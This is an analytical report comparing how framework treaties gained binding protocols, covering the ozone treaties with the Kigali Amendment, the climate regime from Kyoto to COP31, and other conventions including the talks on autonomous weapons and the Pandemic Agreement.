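The 2016 amendment, adopted in Kigali, Rwanda, extended the Protocol to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which had replaced CFCs and HCFCs in cooling equipment. HFCs do not damage the ozone layer, but many warm the climate hundreds or thousands of times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. The Indian Express' *The Kigali Amendment at 10* (2026) traces the amendment to a 2009 proposal by Micronesia and Mauritius. The parties agreed to phase HFCs down without eliminating them. Most developing countries had to freeze their use in 2024. A second group, which includes India, must freeze its use in 2028, make a first cut of 10% in 2032 and reach a cut of 85% in 2047.

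| Meeting | Adjustments took effect | Amendment took effect |
|---|---|---|
| London, June 1990 | March 1991 | August 1992 |
| Copenhagen, November 1992 | September 1993 | June 1994 |
| Vienna, December 1995 | August 1996 | none adopted |
| Kigali, October 2016 | none adopted | January 2019 |

Adjustments took eight to ten months to take effect, and amendments took nineteen to twenty-seven. The real difference was larger, because an adjustment applied to every party from its starting date, while an amendment applied on its starting date only to the parties that had ratified it by then.

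### The assessment panels

Both routes start from expert advice. Under Article 6 of the Protocol, the parties must review the controls at least every four years, beginning in 1990, and must convene expert panels at least a year before each review. The panels have a year to report. Article 2(9) ties adjustments to these assessments, and the London and Vienna decisions open by citing them.

There are now three panels, covering the science of the ozone layer, the environmental effects of its loss, and technology and economics. The first reports, in 1989, confirmed that the 1987 limits were too weak to stop chlorine from rising, which supported the phase-out agreed in London. The 1991 reports, a year before the parties met in Copenhagen, found that ozone was thinning over the middle latitudes, where most people in industrial countries live, as well as over Antarctica. During the Kigali negotiations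 the science of ozone was not in dispute, so the technology panel had a larger role. It reported on which uses of HFCs had workable alternatives, including in very hot countries, and the amendment allows an exemption where high temperatures make the alternatives difficult to use.

The technology panel is unusual in that it tells governments how a given limit would affect a given industry. More than 150 volunteer experts serve on the panel and its committees, according to *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) by the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a service that reports on UN environmental talks. The committees cover foams, fire suppression, methyl bromide, medical and chemical uses, and refrigeration. In July 2026, for example, the fire committee reported that aircraft now in production will need halon 1301 for at least another 50 years, but that it expects supplies to run out around 2035.

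Governments can ignore the panels' advice, especially about money. In May 2026 the technology panel's task force estimated that developing countries would need between $1.28 billion and $1.76 billion from the Fund for 2027 to 2029. Canada, Japan, the European Union and the United States asked for figures based on what countries actually use instead of the most they are allowed to use. In November the parties settled on $695 million, nearly half of it left over from the previous period. The panels have had more influence on decisions about chemicals, probably because their reports arrive on a fixed cycle and governments schedule decisions around them. The next full set of reports is due on 31 December 2026, in time for decisions in 2027, according to SilverLining's *Updates from 35th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2023).

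### Where the machinery fails

Ratification is slow even when nobody objects. UNEP's *Decision XXXVII/17* (2025) listed 169 parties to the Kigali Amendment in November 2025, nine years after its adoption. The head of the ozone secretariat had asked for all 198 to ratify by October 2026. By November 2026, 176 had done so, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*, and the 22 that had not included Iran, Iraq, Qatar and Ukraine, as well as countries in civil war such as Sudan and Myanmar. If the HFC limits had been an adjustment, they would have bound every party in 2017.

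A state can ratify an amendment late and still make its cuts on time. *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, in the Dutch government's treaty database on Overheid.nl, shows that Pakistan ratified in October 2025 and Malta in December 2025. Pakistan is in the group whose freeze starts in 2028, and Malta already had to follow European Union limits on HFCs. Each earlier amendment now has 197 parties, which suggests that almost every state eventually joins. But an amendment's limits on new chemicals do not bind a state until it joins. To discourage states from staying out, the London negotiators added Article 4(9), which treats a state as a non-party for any chemical whose controls it has not accepted, so that the Protocol's trade bans can apply to it.

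Consensus is a more stubborn obstacle. In nearly four decades the parties have never taken a vote. They came close over a minor matter, a seat on the committee that examines breaches of the Protocol. They could not agree in November 2025 on who should fill it, and had to call an extraordinary meeting in Bangkok the following July. The head of the secretariat said openly that they hoped it would not end in a vote. The meeting lasted 50 minutes. UNEP's *Report of the Sixth Extraordinary Meeting of the Parties* (2026) records that Uzbekistan withdrew its candidacy and the parties elected Azerbaijan and four others by acclamation.

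It is hard to tell, then, how much the voting rules matter. The parties may have tightened limits by consensus so often because governments that could be outvoted had a reason to bargain, or because the parties only proposed what everyone would accept. A vote achieves less with amendments, which countries can decline to ratify. India and China argued for years that HFCs belonged under the climate convention. Two-thirds of the parties could in principle have overruled them, but an HFC amendment that two of the largest and fastest-growing users had not ratified would have been of limited value. The Kigali Amendment took seven years largely because the other parties were waiting for India and China.

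The worst weakness is that Article 2(10) requires an amendment to add any chemical to the list, however strong the evidence against it. The 1987 text was less clear, because it referred to the amendment procedure but also provided, in Article 2(10)(b), that a decision to add a chemical took effect once two-thirds of the parties voting had accepted it. The parties deleted that sentence in London. They were willing to let a majority tighten limits they had already accepted, but not add new chemicals.

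The current example is nitrous oxide, which comes largely from natural sources but also from fertiliser. Governments named it in a 1985 annex to the Vienna Convention among the substances thought to affect the ozone layer, but some forty years later the Protocol still does not control it. In July 2026 Lesotho presented a draft request asking the panels only for more information on the gas, then immediately withdrew it. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin still describes a heated debate, in which some delegates argued that nitrous oxide was outside the Protocol's scope. It is outside the present list of chemicals, but Article 2(10) exists to extend that list. The objection that controls would distract from carrying out the Kigali limits is stronger, since the secretariat expects to run short of money by 2031.

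### What the first treaty needs

The ozone governments put their fastest tool, the adjustment, in the Protocol and not in the convention. That was easier to accept, because by then each state knew which chemicals a majority could vote on. A framework convention that gave a majority the same power over unknown future rules would lose signatures. Most of the useful clauses ask for less than that, and negotiators could put them in a first treaty:

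- a stated majority for adopting protocols, so that nobody can bargain for a veto later through the rules of procedure;
- a rule that only the parties to a protocol vote on it;
- a low default number of ratifications for protocols and amendments, with freedom for each protocol to add a threshold based on the activity it controls;
- permission for a protocol to let a qualified majority tighten its existing limits for all its parties, without new ratification;
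- a quick way to add new items to a protocol's controlled list, at least one that binds every party that does not object within six months;
- expert panels that report on fixed dates, with a meeting soon afterwards at which the parties must decide.

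## How the same sequence went for climate change, 1992 to 2026

When governments began to negotiate a climate treaty, the ozone regime was the obvious model. In June 1990 the parties to the Montreal Protocol turned their 50% cut in CFCs into a full phase-out. Six months later the UN General Assembly set up a committee to negotiate a framework convention on climate change. Governments adopted the convention in 1992 and the Kyoto Protocol, which set binding limits, in 1997. The sequence did produce a binding protocol, but Kyoto took more than seven years to enter into force, never limited the emissions of the United States or China, and covered a smaller share of world emissions in its second period than in its first.

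### The ozone model and the 1992 convention

In February 1989 Canada invited legal experts to Ottawa to discuss another model, a comprehensive "law of the atmosphere" along the lines of the UN treaty on the law of the sea. The sea treaty was a discouraging precedent because it had taken nine years to negotiate, and in 1990, eight years after its adoption, too few states had ratified it to bring it into force. By comparison, governments had gone from a framework convention on ozone to cuts with deadlines in thirty months.

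A framework also let governments postpone their main dispute, over emission targets. The European Community and the small island states wanted industrial countries to stabilize their carbon dioxide emissions at 1990 levels by 2000. The United States refused any binding target, and the oil exporters wanted as little as possible. But nearly everyone wanted a text to sign at the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992, and the committee finished one a month before the summit, after fifteen months of talks.

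The climate negotiators copied the form of the ozone treaties but not their timetable. Governments had ended the 1985 ozone talks in Vienna with a draft protocol, one disputed article and a target date, but they ended the climate talks in New York in May 1992 with no draft protocol or target date.

The United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) has all three kinds of clause that a framework normally contains. Its objective is to stabilise greenhouse gas concentrations at a level that would prevent "dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system", but the text gives no number for that level. All parties must publish inventories of their emissions and adopt national programmes. An annual Conference of the Parties (COP), a secretariat and two standing committees carry on the work.

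The industrial countries of 1992, listed in Annex I, accepted a further obligation to adopt policies to limit their emissions. The closest they came to a target was "the aim of returning" to 1990 levels. The drafters put the end of the decade in one sub-paragraph and the 1990 baseline in the next, so that no country could be said to have promised to return to 1990 levels by 2000. A shorter list, Annex II, names the richer states that must also give developing countries financial help. The lists reflected the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which the countries that had caused most of the problem would act first.

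### Kyoto

One provision of the convention could trigger further negotiations. It required the parties to review, at their first meeting, whether the duties of the Annex I countries were adequate. They met in Berlin in the spring of 1995 and found them inadequate. Their decision, the Berlin Mandate, opened talks on numerical limits for emissions, which were due to finish in 1997. It also ruled out any new commitments for developing countries in that round.

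In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution opposing any protocol that limited industrial countries without also setting scheduled limits for developing countries in the same period, or that would seriously harm the American economy. Five months later the US delegation in Kyoto agreed to a 7% emissions cut under a mandate that excluded the developing-country limits the Senate had demanded. President Clinton signed the Protocol in 1998 but never submitted it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001.

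The Kyoto Protocol set a limit on each Annex I country's average yearly emissions of six greenhouse gases in 2008–2012, relative to 1990. Together, the limits were meant to cut these countries' emissions by at least 5%.

| Party | Target for 2008–2012 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| European Community (15 states) | −8% | Met it; took a second target |
| United States | −7% | Never ratified |
| Japan | −6% | Met it with bought credits; took no second target |
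| Canada | −6% | Withdrew in 2012 |
| Russia | 0% | Far below its limit; took no second target |
| Australia | +8% | Joined in 2007; took a second target |

To enter into force, the Protocol needed 55 ratifications, including Annex I countries that had produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide in 1990. The Montreal Protocol had a similar participation threshold, but under Kyoto the biggest emitter, the United States, stayed out. It had produced about 36% of the group's 1990 emissions, and Russia about 17%. The remaining countries accounted for only 47%, so the Protocol could not take effect without Russia. Russia did not ratify until November 2004, after the European Union had agreed terms for its entry to the World Trade Organization, and the Protocol took effect in February 2005.

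By 2010 the countries with working targets produced about 24% of world emissions. Those countries complied. Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen, in a 2016 article in *Climate Policy*, found that only nine of the 36 full participants emitted more than their limit, and that these nine covered the excess with credits. Together, the 36 beat their target by about 2.4 billion tonnes a year, but the article attributes 2.2 billion of that to "hot air", the unused allowances of Russia, Ukraine and other former communist countries whose industry had collapsed after 1990. Full compliance is therefore weak evidence that Kyoto changed much.

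In Doha in 2012 the parties agreed on a second period, 2013–2020, with a combined cut of 18%. Japan, Russia and New Zealand took no targets for it and Canada had withdrawn, so it covered only about 14% of world emissions.

### Copenhagen and Paris

The parties had meanwhile tried to replace Kyoto with a wider agreement. In Bali in 2007 they set a deadline of December 2009, and more than a hundred heads of government came to Copenhagen to meet it. The formal talks failed, but in the last hours the leaders of the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa agreed on a short political text, the Copenhagen Accord. It included a 2°C limit, a promise of finance and an invitation to each country to write down its own pledge. Sudan, Venezuela, Bolivia and a few others objected, so the conference only "took note" of the Accord.

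The Copenhagen Accord contained the design of the next treaty, although it looked like a failure. Countries responsible for most of the world's emissions sent in pledges within months. In Durban in 2011, the parties decided to negotiate, by 2015, an agreement "with legal force" that would apply to all of them.

The convention's parties adopted the Paris Agreement on 12 December 2015, and it entered into force less than eleven months later. Its parties aim to hold warming well below 2°C and to pursue 1.5°C. Each must submit a national pledge (a "nationally determined contribution") every five years, and each new pledge should go further than the last. All must report on their progress, which they review together every five years. Although it is not called a protocol, the agreement works as one, since states join it separately and only parties to the convention may do so.

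World emissions kept rising throughout. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, estimates that they were about 38 billion tonnes in 1990, counting all greenhouse gases as the equivalent weight of carbon dioxide. In 2025 they were 58.4 billion tonnes, a rise of about half, according to the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) figures in Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). UNEP's own growth rates, 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015 and 0.8% a year since 2016, imply a rise closer to two-thirds. The estimates probably differ mostly over land use, where emissions are hard to measure. On either estimate, emissions are much higher than when governments promised to stabilise the atmosphere, though they have grown about half as fast since the Paris Agreement.

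### The missing voting rule

People who follow the talks most often blame consensus. Under the convention each party has one vote, but the parties have never agreed on when to vote. They must adopt their rules of procedure by consensus, as under the Vienna Convention. At the first conference in 1995, Saudi Arabia and other oil producers blocked the rule on voting, according to the Brazilian magazine Super's *Por que a COP31 terminou sem acordo?* Miljö & Utveckling's *Efter Cop31* reports that the parties have since applied all the draft rules except that one, number 42. Chris Bowen, the Australian minister who ran the negotiations at the November 2026 conference, pointed out in National Herald's *COP31 deadlock renews calls to reform UN climate summit decision-making* that changing the consensus requirement would itself take consensus.

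In practice a determined chair can ignore a weak objector, but a text fails when the objector is too important to ignore. Alden Meyer, an American observer who has attended all but one of the conferences, recalls in HeadTopics' *COP31 President Chris Bowen Leads Climate Talks as Emissions Hit Record High* that Saudi and Kuwaiti delegates were waving their nameplates to object when the French chairman, Jean Ripert, brought down his gavel to adopt the convention in 1992. The president of the 2010 conference overrode Bolivia, and the president of the 2012 conference in Doha overrode Russia. Russia retaliated the next summer by blocking the work of a standing committee, and it asked for an agenda item, still open, on how the conference takes decisions.

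The November 2026 conference, COP31 in Antalya, Turkey, failed because some countries rejected a weak text on fossil fuels and others would not accept a stronger one. It ran two days over and ended on 22 November without a "cover decision", the political text that sums up a conference, for the first time since 2009. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected the Turkish and Australian presidency's draft, which left out any clear reference to moving away from fossil fuels. The European Parliament's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026) describes a coalition of oil exporters led by Saudi Arabia, together with Russia, that would not accept any mention of fossil fuels.

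It is unclear whether a vote would have produced the stronger text. The European side counted more than 130 countries in favour of fossil-fuel language, which would be roughly two-thirds of the nearly 200 parties. Chatterjee and Kung (2026) dispute that number in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, written for the Third World Network, which is openly critical of the EU. They report that the African Group, the Arab Group and other blocs with more than a hundred developing countries did not support the EU's demand for a fossil-fuel "roadmap", and that many were ready to adopt the presidency's draft. The two sides were partly counting different things, since a country can accept fossil-fuel language and reject the roadmap. But if Chatterjee and Kung are even half right, a majority vote might well have adopted the weaker text.

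In 2011, Papua New Guinea and Mexico proposed amending the convention to allow voting. The convention lets parties adopt amendments by a three-quarters vote as a last resort. Panama asked in Antalya for a way to replace consensus with a simple majority. According to *The COP we need* (Goodfellow, 2026), a campaigner's account, on the first day of COP31 the parties again put off a decision on voting. The European Commission now plans its own reform proposals, while the Arab Group insists that consensus is the only way forward.

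Consensus explains why so many conference texts are vague, but it explains emissions less well. The ozone parties have never taken a vote either, and governments adopted Kyoto, with its numerical targets, by consensus. A majority vote could not have made the United States ratify Kyoto or imposed a target on China. The ozone parties can use adjustments to tighten limits they have already accepted. The climate parties lack that power, and no rule of procedure for their conference would create it.

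### The fixed list of countries

Annex I did more damage because it fixed the list of rich countries as it stood in 1992. The list left out South Korea, Singapore, the Gulf states and China, which overtook the United States as the largest emitter in about 2006. The convention provided for a review of the lists by the end of 1998, and countries could volunteer to take on Annex I duties. Almost none did, and the parties made only minor changes to the list.

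The ozone negotiators had faced the same demand for fairness. The Montreal Protocol tied a developing country's special treatment to how much of the controlled substances it used and allowed only a fixed delay, so every party knew from the start that the controls would eventually apply to it. The climate treaties had no rule for moving a developing country into the developed group as it grew richer, and any attempt to write one reopened the quarrel over who was to blame.

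American opposition to Kyoto centred on the exclusion of China and India, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026), and the Senate resolution supports that account. But limits for developing countries might not have been enough to bring the United States in. The resolution also set a condition about harm to the economy, and Bush cited the cost as well as the exemptions. The Paris Agreement dropped the division between developed and developing countries for emission pledges, and the United States has left it twice.

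Developing countries also had a reasonable case for not being required to cut emissions. The United States alone has produced nearly a quarter of all the carbon dioxide that people have emitted since 1850, according to AP's *Experts say Trump pullout from UN climate fighting will hurt world* (2026). A treaty that required cuts from India in 1997 would have had little support in Delhi. The mistake was mainly that the duties were divided by naming countries, with no date or income level at which the division would end.

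### Deadlines and renewals

Unlike the Vienna resolution of 1985, the convention did not call for a protocol or set a date for one, which probably delayed the protocol by a couple of years. The review clause made up for much of this by forcing the parties to take up the question at their first meeting. The parties met the deadline they set in Berlin for 1997 and the one they set in Durban for 2015. They missed the one for Copenhagen, even though more leaders attended than at any earlier conference. A deadline brings parties to the negotiations but does little to secure an agreement.

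Most of the delay came later, as the dates for the two regimes show.

| Step | Ozone | Climate |
|---|---|---|
| Convention adopted | March 1985 | May 1992 |
| Protocol adopted | September 1987 | December 1997 |
| Protocol in force | January 1989 | February 2005 |
| First limits start | July 1989 | January 2008 |
| First tightening in force | March 1991 | December 2020 |

The last row shows an important difference in how the parties could tighten their commitments. The ozone parties tightened their limits by adjustment, with no new ratification. Under Kyoto, new targets for a later period required an amendment ratified by three-quarters of the parties, and no country's target could be changed without its written consent. The amendment for the second period reached the required 144 ratifications late in 2020 and entered into force on 31 December, the last day of the period it governed.

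Kyoto's penalty also depended on renewal. A country that missed its target had to make up the excess emissions, plus 30%, in the next period, so the penalty had no effect on a country that refused a new target. Canada avoided the penalty by leaving before the first period ended.

In *Rational design in motion*, the political scientist Alexander Thompson (2010) distinguishes "transformative" flexibility, which lets all the parties change the rules when they learn something new, from "adaptive" flexibility, which lets one party depart from rules that stay as they are. The ozone adjustment is transformative in this sense. Thompson finds that uncertainty explains Kyoto's flexible design in 1997 fairly well, but that self-interest and bargaining power explain the loosening that followed. The bargaining of 2001 fits this finding. Once the United States was out, the others needed Russia and Japan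 to reach the entry-into-force threshold, and both obtained more generous credits for their forests.

### Targets that do not bind

The Paris Agreement solved the renewal problem by giving up on negotiated national targets. A government strengthens its pledge by submitting a new document, and no other country has to ratify anything. It is legally bound to prepare and submit a pledge, pursue measures aimed at meeting it, and report, but not to meet the target itself. Negotiators were careful to preserve this distinction. On the final afternoon in Paris, the American delegation found "shall" where it had expected "should" in the provision on rich countries' economy-wide targets, and the secretariat corrected the word as a drafting error before the agreement was adopted.

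The Paris Agreement's targets were not binding because binding targets would have required a Senate vote that President Obama was certain to lose. The climate lawyer Michael Gerrard told Carbon Brief that Obama joined without asking for Senate approval, on the position that the agreement imposed no binding obligations that would require it.

The UNEP figures give only modest support to critics who say that governments will never cut enough until their pledges bind them. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) reports UNEP's projection that warming would reach 2.8°C by 2100 on current policies and 2.6°C if countries carried out their pledges in full and kept up similar efforts. Full compliance would therefore avoid 0.2°C of warming. The larger problem is how little governments have pledged. Full delivery would cut emissions by 11–15% by 2035, compared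 with 2025, while the lowest path UNEP still thinks possible for 1.5°C requires 45%. Making the pledges binding could even lower them, because a cautious government promises less when others can hold it to its promise.

A legal gap also remains, though it has narrowed. In its July 2025 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice held that states have limited discretion over what they pledge and must use real diligence in carrying out their pledges. The opinion is not binding by itself, but national courts may follow it.

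### The case for the framework

Defenders of the climate regime point to the fall in projected warming. Simon Stiell, who heads the convention's secretariat, told reporters in Antalya that the Paris Agreement had helped bring expected warming at the end of the century down from almost 5°C to 2.6°C, National Herald reports. UNEP puts the projection at the time of Paris at 3 to 3.5°C, so the fall is smaller than Stiell's figures imply, but still real. UNEP gave Paris a key role in it, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025).

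Nobody has a good estimate of how much of the fall is due to the treaty. UNEP's 2026 summary, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), credits solar and wind power, which have grown faster than the most optimistic forecasts, and finds evidence that climate policies have real effects on emissions. But Germany was subsidising solar panels long before 2015, and China had its own industrial reasons to build them. The Paris Agreement surely helped by giving investors a common direction and campaigners a number to hold governments to.

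The improvement has also stopped for now. UNEP's projection of warming if countries carry out their pledges fell from 2.6–2.8°C in 2024 to 2.3–2.5°C in 2025. PBL's *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025) attributes 0.1°C of that drop to a change of method. In 2026 the projection rose back to 2.6°C. Anne Olhoff, a co-author of the UNEP report, attributed the rise to the US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement and to upward revisions of past emissions, according to NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century*. UNEP reported in October 2026 that the world can no longer keep warming to 1.5°C without a substantial overshoot, and that even on the best remaining path warming would peak at 1.7–1.8°C around the middle of the century.

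A second defence is that the institutions keep working when the politics fail. COP31 had no cover decision, but the parties adopted 46 others under the convention, Kyoto and Paris, according to *COP31 adopts 46 climate decisions as Türkiye secures $26B* in the Turkish newspaper Daily Sabah. One ended a long dispute by moving the Adaptation Fund, which pays for protection against climate damage, from Kyoto to Paris. But Carbon Brief calls the results on two of the main subjects fairly limited or procedural. The talks that broke down included those on cutting emissions and on what a national pledge should contain.

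The best argument for the framework is that it survived its first protocol. When Kyoto's coverage shrank to 14% of world emissions, governments still had the objective, the inventories, the yearly meeting and nearly universal membership, and they used them to negotiate Paris. A single treaty containing the Kyoto targets would probably have lost the United States in 2001, and the rest of the structure with it. However, emissions rose by half while governments met every year under the framework, and a conference with 120,000 registered participants can give the impression of action. Climate change was also a harder problem than ozone depletion from the start, because fossil fuels power whole economies and CFCs were the product of one industry. Of the gases that Kyoto covered, only HFCs are now under binding worldwide limits, which were set through the ozone treaties.

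### The American withdrawal

On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States out of 66 international bodies, including the UNFCCC and the IPCC. Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026) does not list the Vienna Convention or the Montreal Protocol. The UN received formal notice of withdrawal from the UNFCCC on 27 February 2026, and the withdrawal takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to United Nations' *United States of America* (2026). In December 2026 the United States is therefore still a party to the convention, but it left the Paris Agreement on 27 January 2026, according to United Nations' *United States of America* (2025). The IPCC has no membership to resign from, so leaving it means no longer taking part or paying.

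No other country has announced that it will leave the convention. The United States had in practice already left. It sent no delegation to the 2025 conference, failed to file its emissions inventory that year and stopped paying its share of the secretariat's core budget, about 22%. Michael Bloomberg and other donors have promised to cover that share. Joanna Depledge, who studies the negotiations at Cambridge, told Carbon Brief that the regime will not collapse, though it might have if the Americans had left ten years earlier. American emissions matter more than the country's absence from the talks. They rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, far more than any other country's.

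Leaving the framework is a bigger step than leaving Paris, because Paris depends on it. Obama and Biden could join Paris on their own authority partly because the Senate had unanimously approved the convention in 1992. A later president who wants to return to Paris will first have to rejoin the convention. The law professors Jean Galbraith and Oona Hathaway think the 1992 vote still counts, so a president could rejoin without the Senate. Depledge thinks a new vote would be needed and sees no way for the United States to return. No court has ruled on the question.

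## How often protocols followed in other framework treaties

Governments went from framework to protocol in thirty months on ozone and in five and a half years on climate, but the results were so different that these two cases can't show what usually happens. This section therefore adds five more treaties: the 1979 convention on cross-border air pollution in Europe and North America, the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity, and two World Health Organization (WHO) treaties, the 2003 tobacco convention and the 2025 Pandemic Agreement.

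| Framework | Adopted | In force | Protocols | Delay to first protocol | What the protocols require |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air pollution | Nov 1979 | Mar 1983 | 8 | 4 years 10 months | Dated limits on emissions, in most of them |
| Conventional weapons | Oct 1980 | Dec 1983 | 5 | None | Bans on two kinds of weapon, limits on others |
| Biodiversity | May 1992 | Dec 1993 | 2, and a supplement | 7 years 8 months | Procedures for trade and for access to genetic material |
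| Tobacco | May 2003 | Feb 2005 | 1 | 9 years 6 months | Detailed controls against smuggling |
| Pandemics | May 2025 | Not yet open for signature | 0 | 18 months so far | Nothing yet |

All four of the older treaties have at least one protocol, but most got their first only after a long wait. The parties to the air pollution treaty adopted their first protocol in 1984, but it only divided the cost of monitoring, and they took another ten months to agree on one that required emission cuts. Governments adopted three protocols together with the weapons convention, then took fifteen years to add a fourth. Excluding the weapons convention, the median wait among the older treaties, ozone and climate is five and a half years, which is the climate treaty's.

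States then had to ratify the protocols. Counting from the framework's adoption, a protocol with specific rules first took effect after just under four years for ozone, nearly eight for air pollution, over eleven for biodiversity, almost thirteen for climate and over fifteen for tobacco.

These are famous treaties, so the sample probably makes the method look more successful than it is. The Basel liability protocol has never taken effect, and the 1995 convention on national minorities has no protocol.

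### Biodiversity and tobacco

A protocol can be binding and precise without addressing the main problem. The biodiversity convention asks states to conserve species and habitats "as far as possible and as appropriate". Its first protocol, the Cartagena Protocol of 2000, covers trade in living genetically modified organisms. An exporter needs the importing country's consent before the first shipment of modified seed for planting, for example. The Nagoya Protocol of 2010 covers genetic material. A drug company that wants to study a plant must get consent from the country that provides it, if that country requires consent, and share the benefits. Neither protocol limits the clearing of forests or the draining of wetlands, which threaten far more species than modified crops do. Governments have set only non-binding targets for these threats, and the UN reported in 2020 that they had fully met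 none of the twenty targets they adopted in 2010.

The tobacco treaty has only one protocol partly because its negotiators put so many detailed rules into the convention itself. In 2000, *From public health to international law* proposed protocols on eight subjects, including advertising and packet design. The negotiators covered both in the main text. Each party must put health warnings on at least 30% of the main surfaces of a packet within three years of joining, and must ban tobacco advertising within five years unless its constitution prevents this. The treaty therefore combines a framework with detailed rules, although it is titled a framework convention.

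Smuggling is the only one of the eight subjects that later got its own protocol. The 2000 article made the case for one with 1997 trade figures, which showed recorded exports of 1,009 billion cigarettes and imports of only 661 billion. Legitimate duty-free sales explained about 45 billion of the gap, and smuggling was the plausible explanation for the remaining 303 billion or so. The article recommended licensing everyone in the trade and putting a serial number on every packet so that officials could trace it. The 2012 protocol requires licences for manufacturers, importers and exporters, and a tracking system that uses unique markings. It took effect in 2018, and well under half of the convention's more than 180 parties have joined.

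No protocol covers tobacco taxes, which the article counted among the most effective ways to cut smoking. The article expected agreement on taxes to be difficult because the same brand could cost one dollar in a poor country and five to seven in a rich one, and because the European Community had needed 35 years to get its own members to agree on minimum tobacco taxes.

### Air pollution: from "endeavour" to national ceilings

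The air pollution convention is the best evidence for starting with loose commitments. It obliges its parties to "endeavour to limit" pollution and to reduce it gradually "as far as possible". *The Evolution of Multilateral Regimes* (Bodansky and Diringer, 2010) explains that the parties hardly agreed on how serious acid rain was when they adopted the convention, so they began with research and joint monitoring, and the findings helped persuade them to act. Over the next twenty years they adopted five protocols limiting the main pollutants from power stations, traffic, industry and farms.

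| Protocol | Requirement | Years from adoption to entry into force |
|---|---|---|
| Helsinki 1985, sulphur | A 30% cut from 1980 levels by 1993, the same for every party | 2.2 |
| Sofia 1988, nitrogen oxides | No more than the 1987 level from the end of 1994 | 2.3 |
| Geneva 1991, organic compounds | A 30% cut by 1999, with easier options for some | 5.9 |
| Oslo 1994, sulphur | A separate ceiling for each country | 4.1 |
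| Gothenburg 1999, four pollutants | A separate ceiling for each country and pollutant by 2010 | 5.5 |

Two more protocols, in 1998, dealt with heavy metals and long-lasting toxic chemicals.

The rules became better as well as stricter. A flat 30% cut is easy to negotiate but ignores where the pollution lands. For the Oslo protocol, scientists first estimated how much acid the soil and water of each area could absorb without damage, and modellers then worked out which countries' cuts would do most to bring acid pollution closer to those limits. Britain had refused to join the Helsinki protocol, but at Oslo it accepted an 80% cut by 2010. The Gothenburg protocol covered sulphur, nitrogen oxides, organic compounds and ammonia together, because several of them can damage the same lake or forest at once.

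Some of this progress looks less impressive on closer inspection. Several countries that signed at Helsinki had already cut their sulphur emissions by 30% or were about to. Britain's acceptance at Oslo came as its newly privatised electricity companies were switching from coal to gas, which contains very little sulphur. Ratification also slowed as the rules became more demanding. Each of the five protocols needed only sixteen ratifications. The first two reached that number in little more than two years, but the later ones took four to six. The convention has 51 parties, while each of its emission protocols has about two to three dozen. Even so, a group that included both sides of the Cold War went from a duty to "endeavour" to numerical ceilings for individual countries in fifteen years. Among other frameworks, only ozone comes close.

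### The weapons convention and autonomous weapons

The weapons convention restricts weapons only through its protocols, and a state must accept at least two of them when it joins. The negotiators thereby avoided the weakness of most frameworks, which is that a state can join and avoid every rule. In October 1995 the parties added a ban on blinding lasers, before any army had come to rely on them.

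The parties to the weapons convention did much less about landmines, which armies did rely on. In May 1996 they tightened the mine protocol but did not ban anti-personnel mines. The governments that wanted a ban wrote their own treaty outside the convention and signed it in Ottawa in December 1997. Another group did the same for cluster bombs in 2008. In 2011 the parties to the weapons convention failed to agree even on a weaker protocol on cluster bombs. They decide by consensus, so one military power can block a proposal, and they have adopted no protocol since 2003.

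Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each strike, have been on the convention's agenda since 2014. In 2026, a group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible set of rules but left open whether the rules would be binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The question then went to the convention's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva, which ended early on 21 November 2026.

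According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the conference gave the expert group two years to develop "an instrument" and recommend its legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol. The conference did not order negotiations on a treaty. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted governments to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026. His disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, said governments had missed an opportunity.

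Most governments want more than this, though counts of them differ. The Red Cross cited 163 states that, in a UN General Assembly committee the month before, had backed a call to negotiate an instrument. Halfway through the conference, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, by the campaign Stop Killer Robots, counted only states that supported a binding one. The gap of 65 may partly reflect which states were present, but it also suggests that many governments are willing to negotiate rules without having decided to be bound by them.

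Postponing the question of legal form helps because opponents of a treaty can help write the rules without giving up their objection, much as governments in Vienna in 1985 agreed to keep drafting a protocol that some of them doubted. But these opponents may also accept strict wording because they expect to keep it voluntary. If the group finishes on time and recommends a protocol, the parties could adopt one in late 2028, more than fourteen years after the talks began, with ratification to follow.

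### The Pandemic Agreement

Governments drafting the Pandemic Agreement also postponed their hardest dispute, leaving it to an annex that, unlike a protocol, will be part of the agreement itself. The World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of the WHO's member states, adopted the agreement on 20 May 2025, according to WHO. No state can sign or ratify the agreement until the Assembly adopts the annex, and it needs sixty ratifications to take effect.

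Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic data from germs that could cause a pandemic. In return, participating manufacturers would give the WHO rapid access to a target of 20% of the vaccines, treatments and tests they were producing in a pandemic, and donate at least half of that share. Gazeta News' *Pandemias* (2026) attributes the deadlock to conflicting interests among developing countries, the United States and the richer European states.

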